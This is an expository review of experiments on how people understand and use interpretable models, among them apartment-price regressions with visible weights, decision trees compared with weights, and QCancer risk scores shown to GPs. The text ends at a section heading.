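The model computes a weighted sum like a linear threshold unit, but it has no threshold and outputs the sum itself as a price in dollars. The version with two inputs is

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore has a predicted price of $840,000. The version with eight inputs keeps these three numbers and adds weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explain 82% of the variation in prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side. The researchers chose the experiment's ordinary apartments so that both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

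The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight inputs, with its weights either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment. They practiced on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, the groups with a model first guessed what it would predict (forward simulation), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

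The researchers had three hypotheses:

- People who saw two weights would be best at predicting the model's output.
- On ordinary apartments, those people would also stay closer to the model's predictions than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights.
- On two unusual apartments, where the model's price was far too high, the groups would differ in how well they corrected it.

They did not register a direction for the last hypothesis, but they expected visible weights to help.

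### Two weights helped, eight did not

The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments, which were worth about $1.2 million each.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| 8 inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
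| 2 inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| 8 inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| no model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first hypothesis held. People who saw two weights gave estimates about $100,000 closer to the model's output than the other groups did, a large difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. People who saw no weights could still go by the predictions they remembered from practice, while those who saw eight may have tried a calculation they couldn't finish.

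Many people evidently did not work out the sum, even when the model had only two weights. Anyone who did would have been off by at most $50,000, because the displayed predictions were rounded to the nearest $100,000.

The results did not support the second hypothesis. Estimates in the two groups it compared deviated from the model's predictions by $155,000 and $151,000, and the gap between the groups was not significant. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, since the model's average error on these apartments was only about $180,000. People who saw two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

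### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The two unusual apartments had many bathrooms for their size, and the model put a large weight on bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, more than $1 million of which came from the bathrooms.

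People who saw the weights corrected the model's price for the invented apartment less than people who did not. The published statistics imply that their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction, a small difference of 0.19 standard deviations. For the real apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the prediction, but people who saw the weights were further from the actual price. People who had no model were the most accurate on this apartment.

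A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same. Participants who saw two weights were off by $12,000 when predicting the model's output, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the others, and again did not follow the model more closely. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw weights were about $7,000 closer to the model's prediction of about $150,000, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations and relatively larger than in the first experiment. The extra confidence seen in the first experiment did not reappear.

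In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after a prediction of $1.2 million scores 0.5. The average was 0.64 for people who saw two weights and 0.60 for those who had the eight-input model with hidden weights, which is again not a significant difference. In a broader comparison in the appendix, which pools both sizes of model, people moved significantly further when they could see the weights. But in the first experiment the same comparison showed a difference in the opposite direction, so seeing the weights had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model.

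This time, visible weights did not make people any worse at correcting the unusual apartments.

### Overload or anchoring

One of the researchers' two explanations for why the harm disappeared was information overload. People busy with a display full of weights might overlook the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment without a model, so they had a better chance of noticing the layout.

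The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's output while they estimated the price. Those who saw two weights guessed that output well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guess was too high too. People who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw the first estimate they had made without the model.

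The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a message flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Group | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
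|---|---|---|
| weights shown, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| weights shown, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations for both apartments. The difference was no longer significant when the message was shown. The harm from seeing the weights returned when people had no guess of their own to anchor on, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

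The overload explanation is doubtful because two weights are not much information and nobody measured where people were looking. The message also did more than direct attention, since calling an apartment a possible outlier hints that the model may be wrong about it. The weights may also have made the high price seem justified. Someone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 can use that to explain the $1.5 million price and may not ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much.

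The researchers write that the same weight helped them design some of the unusual apartments, because it showed them that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness and had time to think, while the participants were trying to get through a list of apartments. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

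### Hundreds of words instead of two numbers

People may learn a model better if they can experiment with it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let online workers edit hotel reviews and see how a model's output changed. The model classified each review as genuine or fake. It was a bag-of-words logistic regression, which has one weight per word and ignores word order. It was right about 88% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

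Participants first guessed the model's prediction for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction, without changing the review's description of the stay. While editing the 20 training reviews, a control group of 25 saw only the model's changing output, and another group of 25 also saw highlights based on the words' weights. Both groups worked on ten test reviews without highlights, one after every two training reviews.

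| Result | No weights | Weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| correct guesses of the verdict | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| verdicts reversed, training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| verdicts reversed, test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| drop in model's confidence, training | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| drop in model's confidence, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

The weights clearly helped people while they were on the screen, but they did not help them predict the model's verdict. Both groups did barely better than chance, although each participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. Arora and colleagues describe the 3-point advantage on the test reviews as statistically significant, but their table gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

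The fake-review task was a harder test than the apartment task because the weights appeared only after each guess, so people had to remember the weights of a review's words. In the apartment task, they could look at two weights and do the sum. Most people also know that larger apartments cost more, but not which ordinary words suggest a fake review.

Having many inputs makes a linear model's verdict hard to predict, even for someone with a good memory. Suppose a review has 100 different words whose contributions are independent, similar in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. A person who knew ten of the weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would predict the verdict correctly only about 60% of the time. Editing the review to shift its score is much easier, because replacing a heavily weighted word pushes the score in a known direction whatever the other 99 words contribute.

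A short list of words helped people edit reviews to change a model's verdict. Arora and colleagues also used BERT, a neural network for text, and trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. One group saw its weights as highlights, plus the 20 strongest words for each verdict. When they edited test reviews without this help, they reversed 32% of BERT's verdicts, compared with 12% for the control group, but they guessed BERT's verdicts no better than the control group.

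### Reading more than the explanation contains

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 adults in the United Kingdom, about 80% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted a high or low risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants were given a logistic regression and the rest a decision tree.

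Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and person. For every explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it leaves open | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
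|---|---|---|---|
| bar chart of each input's overall importance | how an input affects one person's result | 68% | about 20% |
| map of the predictions as two inputs vary | how important those two inputs are | 85% | about 24% |
| a change that would reverse the prediction | how important the changed inputs are | 53% | 39% |
| the model itself, as an equation or a tree | the combined effect of the inputs | 50% | about 27% |

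Xuan and colleagues report only the 39% in the last column, but the other three figures can be calculated from their regression results. Participants drew an unsupported conclusion 61% to 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone choosing among the three answers at random. They did so most often with the two explanations they understood best, and those who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better at spotting the open ones. Participants recognised the open statements slightly more often with logistic regression than with decision trees.

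The mistake arises because, for logistic regression, Xuan and colleagues based each bar in the chart on the absolute value of a weight, which removes its sign. One of the open statements claimed that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Most people would expect this from general knowledge, but they couldn't confirm it from the chart. A similar chart of the pneumonia model would have included a bar for asthma but not shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, so a reader would probably have assumed the opposite.

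These percentages may overstate the problem. A participant who called the BMI statement true may have been using common sense rather than misreading the chart. The last row is also debatable for logistic regression, because someone with all the weights can in principle calculate the combined effect of several inputs. But the 50% in that row is still concerning, since participants could see the whole model. The result was about the same for both types of model.

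### From apartments to patients

The apartment experiments support showing people two weights if the aim is for them to predict a model's output. They don't show how many weights are too many, because nobody tested three, four or five. They also can't separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of the difficulty of the arithmetic. Multiplying a floor area by its weight is harder than adding a point for an earlier seizure, so people who struggled with eight apartment weights might still manage the six findings in 2HELPS2B.

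The evidence that visible weights distract people from errors is narrower. Every unusual apartment had too many bathrooms for its size, so all the tests relied on the same flaw in the same model. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments and was modest. A shift of $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million is about 2.5%. A comparable shift in a patient's estimated risk would change a yes/no decision only if the risk was already close to the cut-off.

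Doctors might also be more or less prone to the mistake than the workers. The workers received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 however well they did, while a doctor who misses an error may harm a patient. Doctors also know much more about patients than most of these workers knew about Manhattan apartments, and might spot a strange combination of findings at once. But a doctor on a busy ward may have even less time to look at the patient's data separately from the score.

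## Wine and mushrooms: weights compared with if-then rules

The apartment experiments compared people who saw a model's weights with people who did not. A model can also be shown as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that need no arithmetic. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how well laypeople could use weights and trees. Which worked better depended on the data and on whether people could see the explanation or had to remember it.

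### Two summaries of one network

The researchers trained one small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each used six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's height. Participants saw the categories only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which limited the influence of what they already knew.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression and a decision tree to imitate each network. The logistic regression appeared as a table with each attribute's value, a bar showing how high that value was, and its weight. The bias was a constant called the "adjustment". A total above zero meant Type 2. The tree appeared as a flowchart.

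Participants had to predict the network's answer, not the explanation's. In the main experiment, the researchers chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Someone who followed either explanation perfectly would therefore be right in 90% of trials.

### What people did with weights and trees

First, 24 university students talked through their reasoning as they worked. Some of those who saw weights tried to calculate the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mushroom's height of 7 has a weight of 90, its width of 4 has a weight of −60, and the bias is −100. The height contributes 630 and the width −240, so the total with the bias is 290 and the answer is Type 2. Students rarely did such a sum exactly. They skipped small contributions and compared the large ones, which works unless the total is close to zero.

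Other students used only the bars and the signs of the weights, ignoring the size of the weights. One expected Type 2 if a wine's alcohol looked high and its pH and "vinegar taint" (acetic acid) looked low. These students also learned from the network's answers. One, surprised by an answer, decided that sulphates mattered more than expected.

Students who saw a tree traced a path through it. In one trial, three comparisons were enough to classify a wine as Type 2. Its alcohol, at 13%, was above the first cut-off of 11%, its vinegar taint was below the next cut-off of 0.56, and its sulphates, at 0.77, were above the last cut-off of 0.5. Tracing the path from memory was harder, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the right cut-off was 0.72.

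The students also had to change one attribute so that the network's answer would change, which is counterfactual simulation in its original sense. One student with weights had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 on height. Since 290 divided by 90 is about 3.2, the student reduced the height by 4, which lowers the total by 360 to −70. Students with a tree moved a value across a cut-off, either at the top of the tree or at the end of the path. The last cut-off is usually the safer choice because the neighbouring leaf mostly has the opposite answer, while crossing the first leads to another branch that may end in the same answer. Some students repeated an earlier change.

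People who saw weights may have used different strategies because they had to multiply. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a follow-up with 20 students, one version of the screen showed contributions to each prediction as coloured bars, so students didn't need to multiply. Everyone who saw these bars added them up, usually starting with the largest. When the bars showed importance but not direction, students again used several strategies. One was to look at the bars and ignore the attribute values, which misses part of the pattern because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

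### The main experiment

The main experiment had 340 participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Each saw weights, a tree, or a random mix of the two. The simpler versions had three weights or a tree of depth 2 (at most two questions), and the more complex ones had six weights or a tree of depth 3. Participants made 40 predictions and learned the network's answer after each one. They then tried to change the answer in 40 more trials without feedback. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

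| Task | Weights | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| predict, wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| predict, wine, explanation in view | – | 74.8% |
| predict, mushrooms, explanation hidden | – | 63.9% |
| predict, mushrooms, explanation in view | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| change the answer, wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first four rows. Dashes mark results that Bin Rawshan and colleagues show only in a graph. They report that people with weights did not do significantly better when they could see the weights, while people with trees did 11 to 15 percentage points better when they could see the trees. They conclude that weights are easier to internalise than trees.

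That may be right, but the weights may also have helped people little even while they were on the screen. Anyone who sees the network's answer after every prediction can learn that strong wines tend to be Type 2 without looking at a weight. No group worked without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much either form helped. On mushrooms, people with weights scored 65.6%, well below the 90% they could have scored by getting the sign of every total right. If people made mistakes equally often whether or not the explanation matched the network, those with weights got the sign right about 70% of the time, while those with a tree reached the right leaf about 86% of the time.

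The instructions may also have given weights an advantage in the wine task. The tutorial for weights suggested the shortcut of focusing on attributes with large contributions. Its example was that high vinegar taint usually means Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates are also high, a hint participants could use even when the explanation was hidden. The tutorial for trees explained only how to follow a path.

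The number of weights or questions had no significant effect, whereas in the apartment experiment people did far worse with eight weights than with two. Here they needed only the sign of the total, not its size, and the shortcut could reduce six weights to two or three. The test could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because each combination of data, explanation and complexity had about 28 people on average, compared with about 250 per group in the apartment experiment.

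### Changing the tree's answer but not the network's

The widest gap in the table, 43.6% against 26.8%, may partly reflect how the task was set up and scored, not just how hard people find it to work backwards from a tree. A change counted as a success only if it altered the network's answer, and people were told to change the attribute as little as possible. Suppose a wine has 11.4% alcohol and the tree's cut-off is 11%. Lowering the alcohol to 10.9% takes the wine across the tree's cut-off, but the network has no cut-off there, so its score changes gradually and may stay on the same side of its own threshold.

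The researchers built simulated users from the students' strategies. With the wine tree in view, those who moved a value across a cut-off changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. Those who divided the total by a weight changed the logistic regression's answer 57% of the time and the network's 47% of the time. These results suggest that the simulated tree users were no worse at using their explanation, but that the tree was a poorer guide to where the network's answer changes.

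The 90% agreement between explanation and network did not reveal this, because it was measured only on the original cases. An explanation can agree closely with the network on ordinary cases even if it puts the decision boundary in the wrong place, and a person who wants to change a decision needs to know where that boundary is. For mushrooms, the three groups did not differ significantly on this task.

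### The 300 people who failed the screening

The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test after the tutorial, 47% of the 640 who took it. The questions covered basics, such as whether a positive total means Type 2 and whether a tree follows a single path for each case.

The results therefore describe laypeople who had already shown they could read the display. If the other 300 had continued and guessed every answer, accuracy with the mushroom tree in view would have been about 65% instead of 78.7%, and accuracy with the weights about 58% instead of 65.6%. These estimates are probably too low, since some people must have failed through haste and others might have learned with practice. Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't report which questions people got wrong, so it is unclear whether weights or trees caused more of the failures.

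The exclusions make sense for a study of how people reason with an explanation once they understand it, but they weaken any claim that laypeople in general can use a small tree or a handful of weights. The evidence covers only about half of the people who tried, and a hospital that shows patients a score can't replace the ones who misread it.

### A simulated reader

To explain the results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. It has three main parts.

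The first is memory. Each weight or cut-off has an activation, which depends on how long ago the person used it:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use. CoXAM also adds random noise and subtracts a penalty if the item doesn't match what the person is trying to recall. The person remembers the item only if its activation is above a personal threshold. A weight last read 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.1) = −2.3. If the person also read it 25 seconds ago, the activation is ln(0.1 + 0.2) = −1.2. With a threshold of −2, the person would usually remember the second weight and forget the first.

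One possible reason trees are hard to use from memory is that each question requires the person to recall the attribute, its cut-off and where the branch leads. A path through three questions takes ten recalls, including the answer at the end. If each succeeded 90% of the time, the person would complete the path only about 35% of the time. Forgetting one weight in a linear rule removes only one contribution from the total.

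The second part turns evidence into a choice. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

|sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute values.

For the invented mushroom, the contributions of 630 and −240 sum to 390 and their absolute values sum to 870, which gives a ratio of 0.45. If both contributions were positive, the ratio would be 1. Answers are faster and more reliable when the evidence is stronger. For trees, the evidence is stronger when the values are further from the cut-offs.

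The third part chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

value = probability of being right − γ × seconds needed,

where γ measures how much the person minds spending time. With the wine explanation in view, judging by signs and bars gave the simulated users 75.5% accuracy in 11.2 seconds, while tracing the tree gave 72.1% in 8.7 seconds. Anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second should use the tree. When CoXAM simulated people who saw a mix of weights and trees, it mostly chose the tree.

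CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracies well. When the task was to predict the network's answer, CoXAM's accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. When the task was to change the answer, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. But the researchers fitted three settings to each participant and tested CoXAM against the same participants' results, so these figures don't show how well it would predict new people's accuracy.

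CoXAM is much less precise about single answers. Each model's score measures how improbable a person's 40 answers are under that model, so lower is better. A coin toss would score 27.7. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 60% to a person's actual answer. For people with the mushroom tree, a model that assumes they follow the tree with occasional slips did nearly as well (21.7 compared with CoXAM's 20.7), and did better once the comparison penalised CoXAM for its extra settings.

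CoXAM's account of why people prefer certain strategies is also less well supported than the model's fit to the data. In the simulations, rough calculation did worse than judging by signs and bars on the wine data but better on the mushroom data. The researchers attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. But CoXAM allows two seconds for any calculation, however large the numbers, and doubling every contribution leaves its measure of evidence unchanged. The difference must come from something else, perhaps how often the contributions cancel out. The mushroom weights that students mentioned, such as 90 and −500, also don't look easy to multiply.

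### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier studies had produced conflicting evidence. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Participants worked out each model's yes/no output for one set of inputs, then again with one value changed. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

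| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| original inputs | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| one value changed | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Trees clearly did better than logistic regression, but the logistic regression required a lot of arithmetic. In one example, participants had to multiply −218 by 0.2 and −220 by −0.09, do three more multiplications, add the results, and then apply the sigmoid with a calculator or search engine. Applying the sigmoid was unnecessary, because it gives at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. The students in 2026 knew that only the sign mattered and could stop at a rough estimate.

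Slack and colleagues found that accuracy with trees also fell as the number of steps rose, and one of their trees needed ten questions for some inputs. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no effect of complexity, but they compared only depths of 2 and 3, so their result is little evidence about large trees.

In Hase and Bansal's 2020 study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, weights seemed to help people more than rules did. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some saw explanations from LIME, which fits a linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one case and shows the weights. Others saw rules from Anchor, which finds conditions under which the output almost always stays the same, similar to probabilistic sufficient reasons. On income data, LIME raised participants' accuracy at predicting a neural network's output by 11.3 percentage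 points (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1), and Anchor raised it by 5.0 points (−3.6 to 13.6). On film reviews, neither made a clear difference.

This is weak evidence that weights beat rules. Hase and Bansal compared each method with a no-explanation baseline, not with the other methods, and the 6-point gap between LIME and Anchor is only about as large as its standard error. The LIME result was also the strongest of ten, from five methods and two kinds of data. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would still give a result this strong about 13% of the time.

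An Anchor rule also differs from a decision tree in that it applies only to some cases, while a tree gives an answer for every case. For one film review, the rule was the single word "bittersweet". When Hase and Bansal replaced that word with "teary", the rule no longer applied, so it could not help anyone predict that the verdict would change. Evidence that people struggle with Anchor rules is therefore only weak evidence that they would struggle with a tree.

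The studies also differed in how much participants had to remember. In the 2019 study, the model stayed in view, which suits trees. In one of Hase and Bansal's tests, participants studied 16 explained examples and then predicted new cases without looking back, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. LIME produces new weights for each example, so participants could not memorise a single list. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) reports that people remember explanations better when they get one general set of weights with a few adjustments for special cases than when every case has its own explanation.

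Which form works better also depends on the data. The researchers in the 2019 study created datasets on which all three kinds of model were 100% accurate, so the trees won only because people could follow them more easily. In 2026, weights suited the wine data and trees suited the mushroom data, because the relationships in the wine data are closer to straight lines. Some rules also suit only one of the two forms. A tree needs two questions to check "both or neither", a rule that a single linear threshold unit cannot represent. The unit can represent the counting rule "at least 10 of these 20 signs", but a tree needs at least 184,756 leaves to do so.

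## The QCancer score: doctors and patients shown the weights

QCancer is a regression model that estimates the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) can use it when deciding whom to refer to a specialist. According to Macmillan Cancer Support, an average GP sees seven or eight new cancers a year, excluding most skin cancers, among hundreds or possibly thousands of patients with symptoms that could indicate cancer. Studies of QCancer have measured three things that are easy to confuse: whether people understand an explanation of the score, whether they trust it, and whether they make better decisions with it.

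### From symptoms to a percentage

QCancer's inputs are facts that a patient knows or that a GP's records contain, such as age, body mass index (BMI), smoking, family history, earlier illnesses and current symptoms. The 2013 version for men, which its developers fitted to the records of 1.26 million men, covers nine types of cancer. Each type has its own weights and bias, so every patient gets nine scores, s₁ to s₉. The probability of type k is

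exp(sₖ)/(1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉)),

where the 1 stands for having no cancer. With a single type of cancer, this would be the sigmoid. Age and BMI pass through curves before the model weights them, so no single number is the weight of one year of age.

Because QCancer adds the weights together, their effects on the odds multiply. In the men's version, difficulty swallowing multiplies the odds of stomach or gullet cancer, compared with no cancer, by 46. Indigestion multiplies them by 7 and loss of appetite by 3. The developers' published example implies that a 60-year-old heavy smoker without symptoms has about a 0.2% risk of this cancer. Difficulty swallowing alone would raise his risk to about 7%, indigestion to about 1% and loss of appetite to about 0.5%. All three together multiply the odds by 46 × 7 × 3 = 966, and QCancer gives him a risk of 58.6%. Adding the three separate risks would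 give less than 9%.

GPs normally see only the resulting percentage. The decision support tool that Macmillan describes runs alongside a practice's electronic records and offers a prompt, a symptom checker and a way to sort patients by risk. Queen Mary University of London's *New algorithms can help GPs predict which of their patients have undiagnosed cancer* describes successor models that cover 15 types of cancer and also use blood test results.

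### The percentage without the weights

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) tested whether the percentage alone changes what doctors do. They gave 157 GPs in England, seven of them trainees, 20 written descriptions each of invented patients with possible bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs estimated the risk and rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw QCancer's estimate, without being told the algorithm's name or shown its weights, and answered again.

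The GPs changed their rating in 808 of the 3,140 responses (26%), but switched between referring and not referring in only 95 (3%). Kostopoulou and colleagues judged the decisions against the 3% risk threshold of NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. They counted a decision as appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient whose QCancer risk was at least 3%, or unlikely to refer one whose risk was lower. An "uncertain" rating counted as inappropriate. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%.

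The published counts allow a finer breakdown.

| Change after seeing QCancer's estimate | Responses | Agreement with the 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 2,332 | unchanged |
| stronger or weaker rating on the same side | 352 | unchanged |
| from uncertain to a decision | 199 | 163 agreed afterwards |
| from a decision to uncertain | 162 | 57 had agreed before |
| from one decision to the opposite | 95 | 77 agreed afterwards |

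When GPs changed sides, they were right by this standard about four times out of five. Most of the overall improvement came from GPs who had been uncertain. If we leave out every response with an uncertain rating before or after, the improvement shrinks to about two percentage points, from 75.2% to 77.5%.

The standard is partly circular, however, because QCancer's own estimate determined which decision was right. The patients were invented, so nobody could check who had cancer. A GP who followed QCancer and knew the threshold would have scored 100% even if QCancer were badly wrong. The result shows that doctors will follow a guideline more closely when they see the number it depends on, which is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that they found more cancers.

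The GPs also learned a little about QCancer from its outputs. Their initial estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 percentage points on the first day and 15.7 points on the second, when they saw ten new patients. The improvement was real but small, given that half the patients had a QCancer risk below about 4%.

### Why the decisions moved so little

GPs initially overestimated the risk, compared with QCancer, in 70% of responses and underestimated it in 23%. The odds that they would change their rating were about three times as high after an underestimate. Several said that a high number from the algorithm worried them but a low one did not reassure them. After seeing QCancer's estimates, GPs were still likely to refer in 68% of cases, although about half the patients had a risk of 3% or less.

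One reason may be that doctors move their estimates only part of the way towards the algorithm's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that GPs gave QCancer's estimate and their own about equal weight on average. A GP who starts at 20% and sees an estimate of 2% would settle on 11%, still far above the threshold. Among responses where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%. That was most of the way to QCancer's average of 3.5%, but still more than twice the threshold.

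Doctors can also agree about the risk and disagree about what to do. Referring at a risk of 3% means accepting about 32 needless referrals for each cancer found. A GP who would accept 99 should refer at 1%, and a more accurate estimate would not change her decision if it stayed between 1% and 3%. In the 2022 experiment, nobody told the GPs about the 3% threshold, and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

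Previous research had suggested that a doctor's inclination to refer is fairly stable. To find out what explains it, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, had 200 GPs judge patients with an algorithm's help. They then asked the GPs how they valued the benefits and harms of referral, how serious they considered each kind of error, and how many false alarms they would accept. These attitudes are part of the doctor's own threshold for referral, and a chart of the model's weights doesn't show them.

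Reading about the algorithm made no detectable difference to GPs' decisions either. In the 2022 experiment, half the GPs read a short description saying that the algorithm came from the records of 2.5 million patients and gave higher risks to patients with cancer than to those without about 90% of the time. Of the 80 who read it, 72 said they would definitely or probably trust the algorithm's estimates. At the end, this group had a slightly better opinion of the algorithm than the other half, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

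The conditions were also unusually favourable to the algorithm. Each GP had to look at its estimate and reconsider, whereas only 28 of the 157 actively used any cancer risk calculator at work. In a real consultation, a warning may appear while the patient is talking. In *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, Burns, Fletcher and colleagues use a trial of different cancer tools to explore how such interruptions affect GPs' thinking.

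### A chart of the weights

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 follow-up in which Pálfi and colleagues showed GPs a chart with each QCancer prediction. The chart displayed the relative weights of the patient's characteristics, based on the algorithm's regression coefficients. It did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice. Pálfi and colleagues speculated that the GPs had trouble understanding the chart.

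They may be right, because a bar proportional to a regression coefficient shows log-odds, and few doctors think in log-odds. But better understanding might not have changed the result. In the apartment experiments, people who saw two weights predicted the model's output better but followed its advice no more closely.

Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. A GP already knows that difficulty swallowing is a warning sign, so a long bar next to it confirms that the model is sensible but doesn't show whether the model's 4% is a better estimate than her own 15%. And if she is mainly worried about the harm of missing a cancer, the chart doesn't address that.

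A good explanation should raise trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. These changes can cancel out in an average trust rating, so an unchanged average doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed. An experiment can detect them only if it includes both kinds of cases.

### Two explanations for one patient

Rago and colleagues then tested whether a different explanation would work better. They used a 15-input version of QCancer's estimate for stomach and gullet cancer, and compared each patient with a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex with a BMI of 25. One of their invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. Her estimated risk on QCancer is 31.9%.

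The first explanation was a bar chart of Shapley values, computed with SHAP using the healthy person as the baseline. The second used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one finding to its healthy value, leaves the rest alone and measures how much the risk changes. The table gives the Occlusion-1 results for this patient and the factor by which each finding multiplies her odds.

| Finding | Occlusion-1 result, in percentage points | Her risk without it | Factor on the odds |
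|---|---|---|---|
| difficulty swallowing | +30.8 | 1.1% | 42 |
| age 65 instead of 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% | 14 |
| indigestion | +22.1 | 9.8% | 4.3 |
| heavy smoking | +17.7 | 14.2% | 2.8 |
| loss of appetite | +11.3 | 20.6% | 1.8 |
| BMI of 30.6 instead of 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% | 0.9 |

The Occlusion-1 results total 108 percentage points, although her whole risk is only 31.9%. They overlap because the findings multiply one another's effects. Without difficulty swallowing, her risk is only 1.1%, so also removing the indigestion can't lower it by another 22 points. The bars also make difficulty swallowing and age look almost equally important, while the last column shows that one multiplies her odds by three times as much as the other. Occlusion-1 is easier to describe than SHAP, but its numbers can't be read as shares of the risk.

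Rago and colleagues showed Occlusion-1 either as a chart or as a list of sentences. They made no text version of SHAP because they could not find a short, faithful way to put its averages into words.

### Which explanation people preferred

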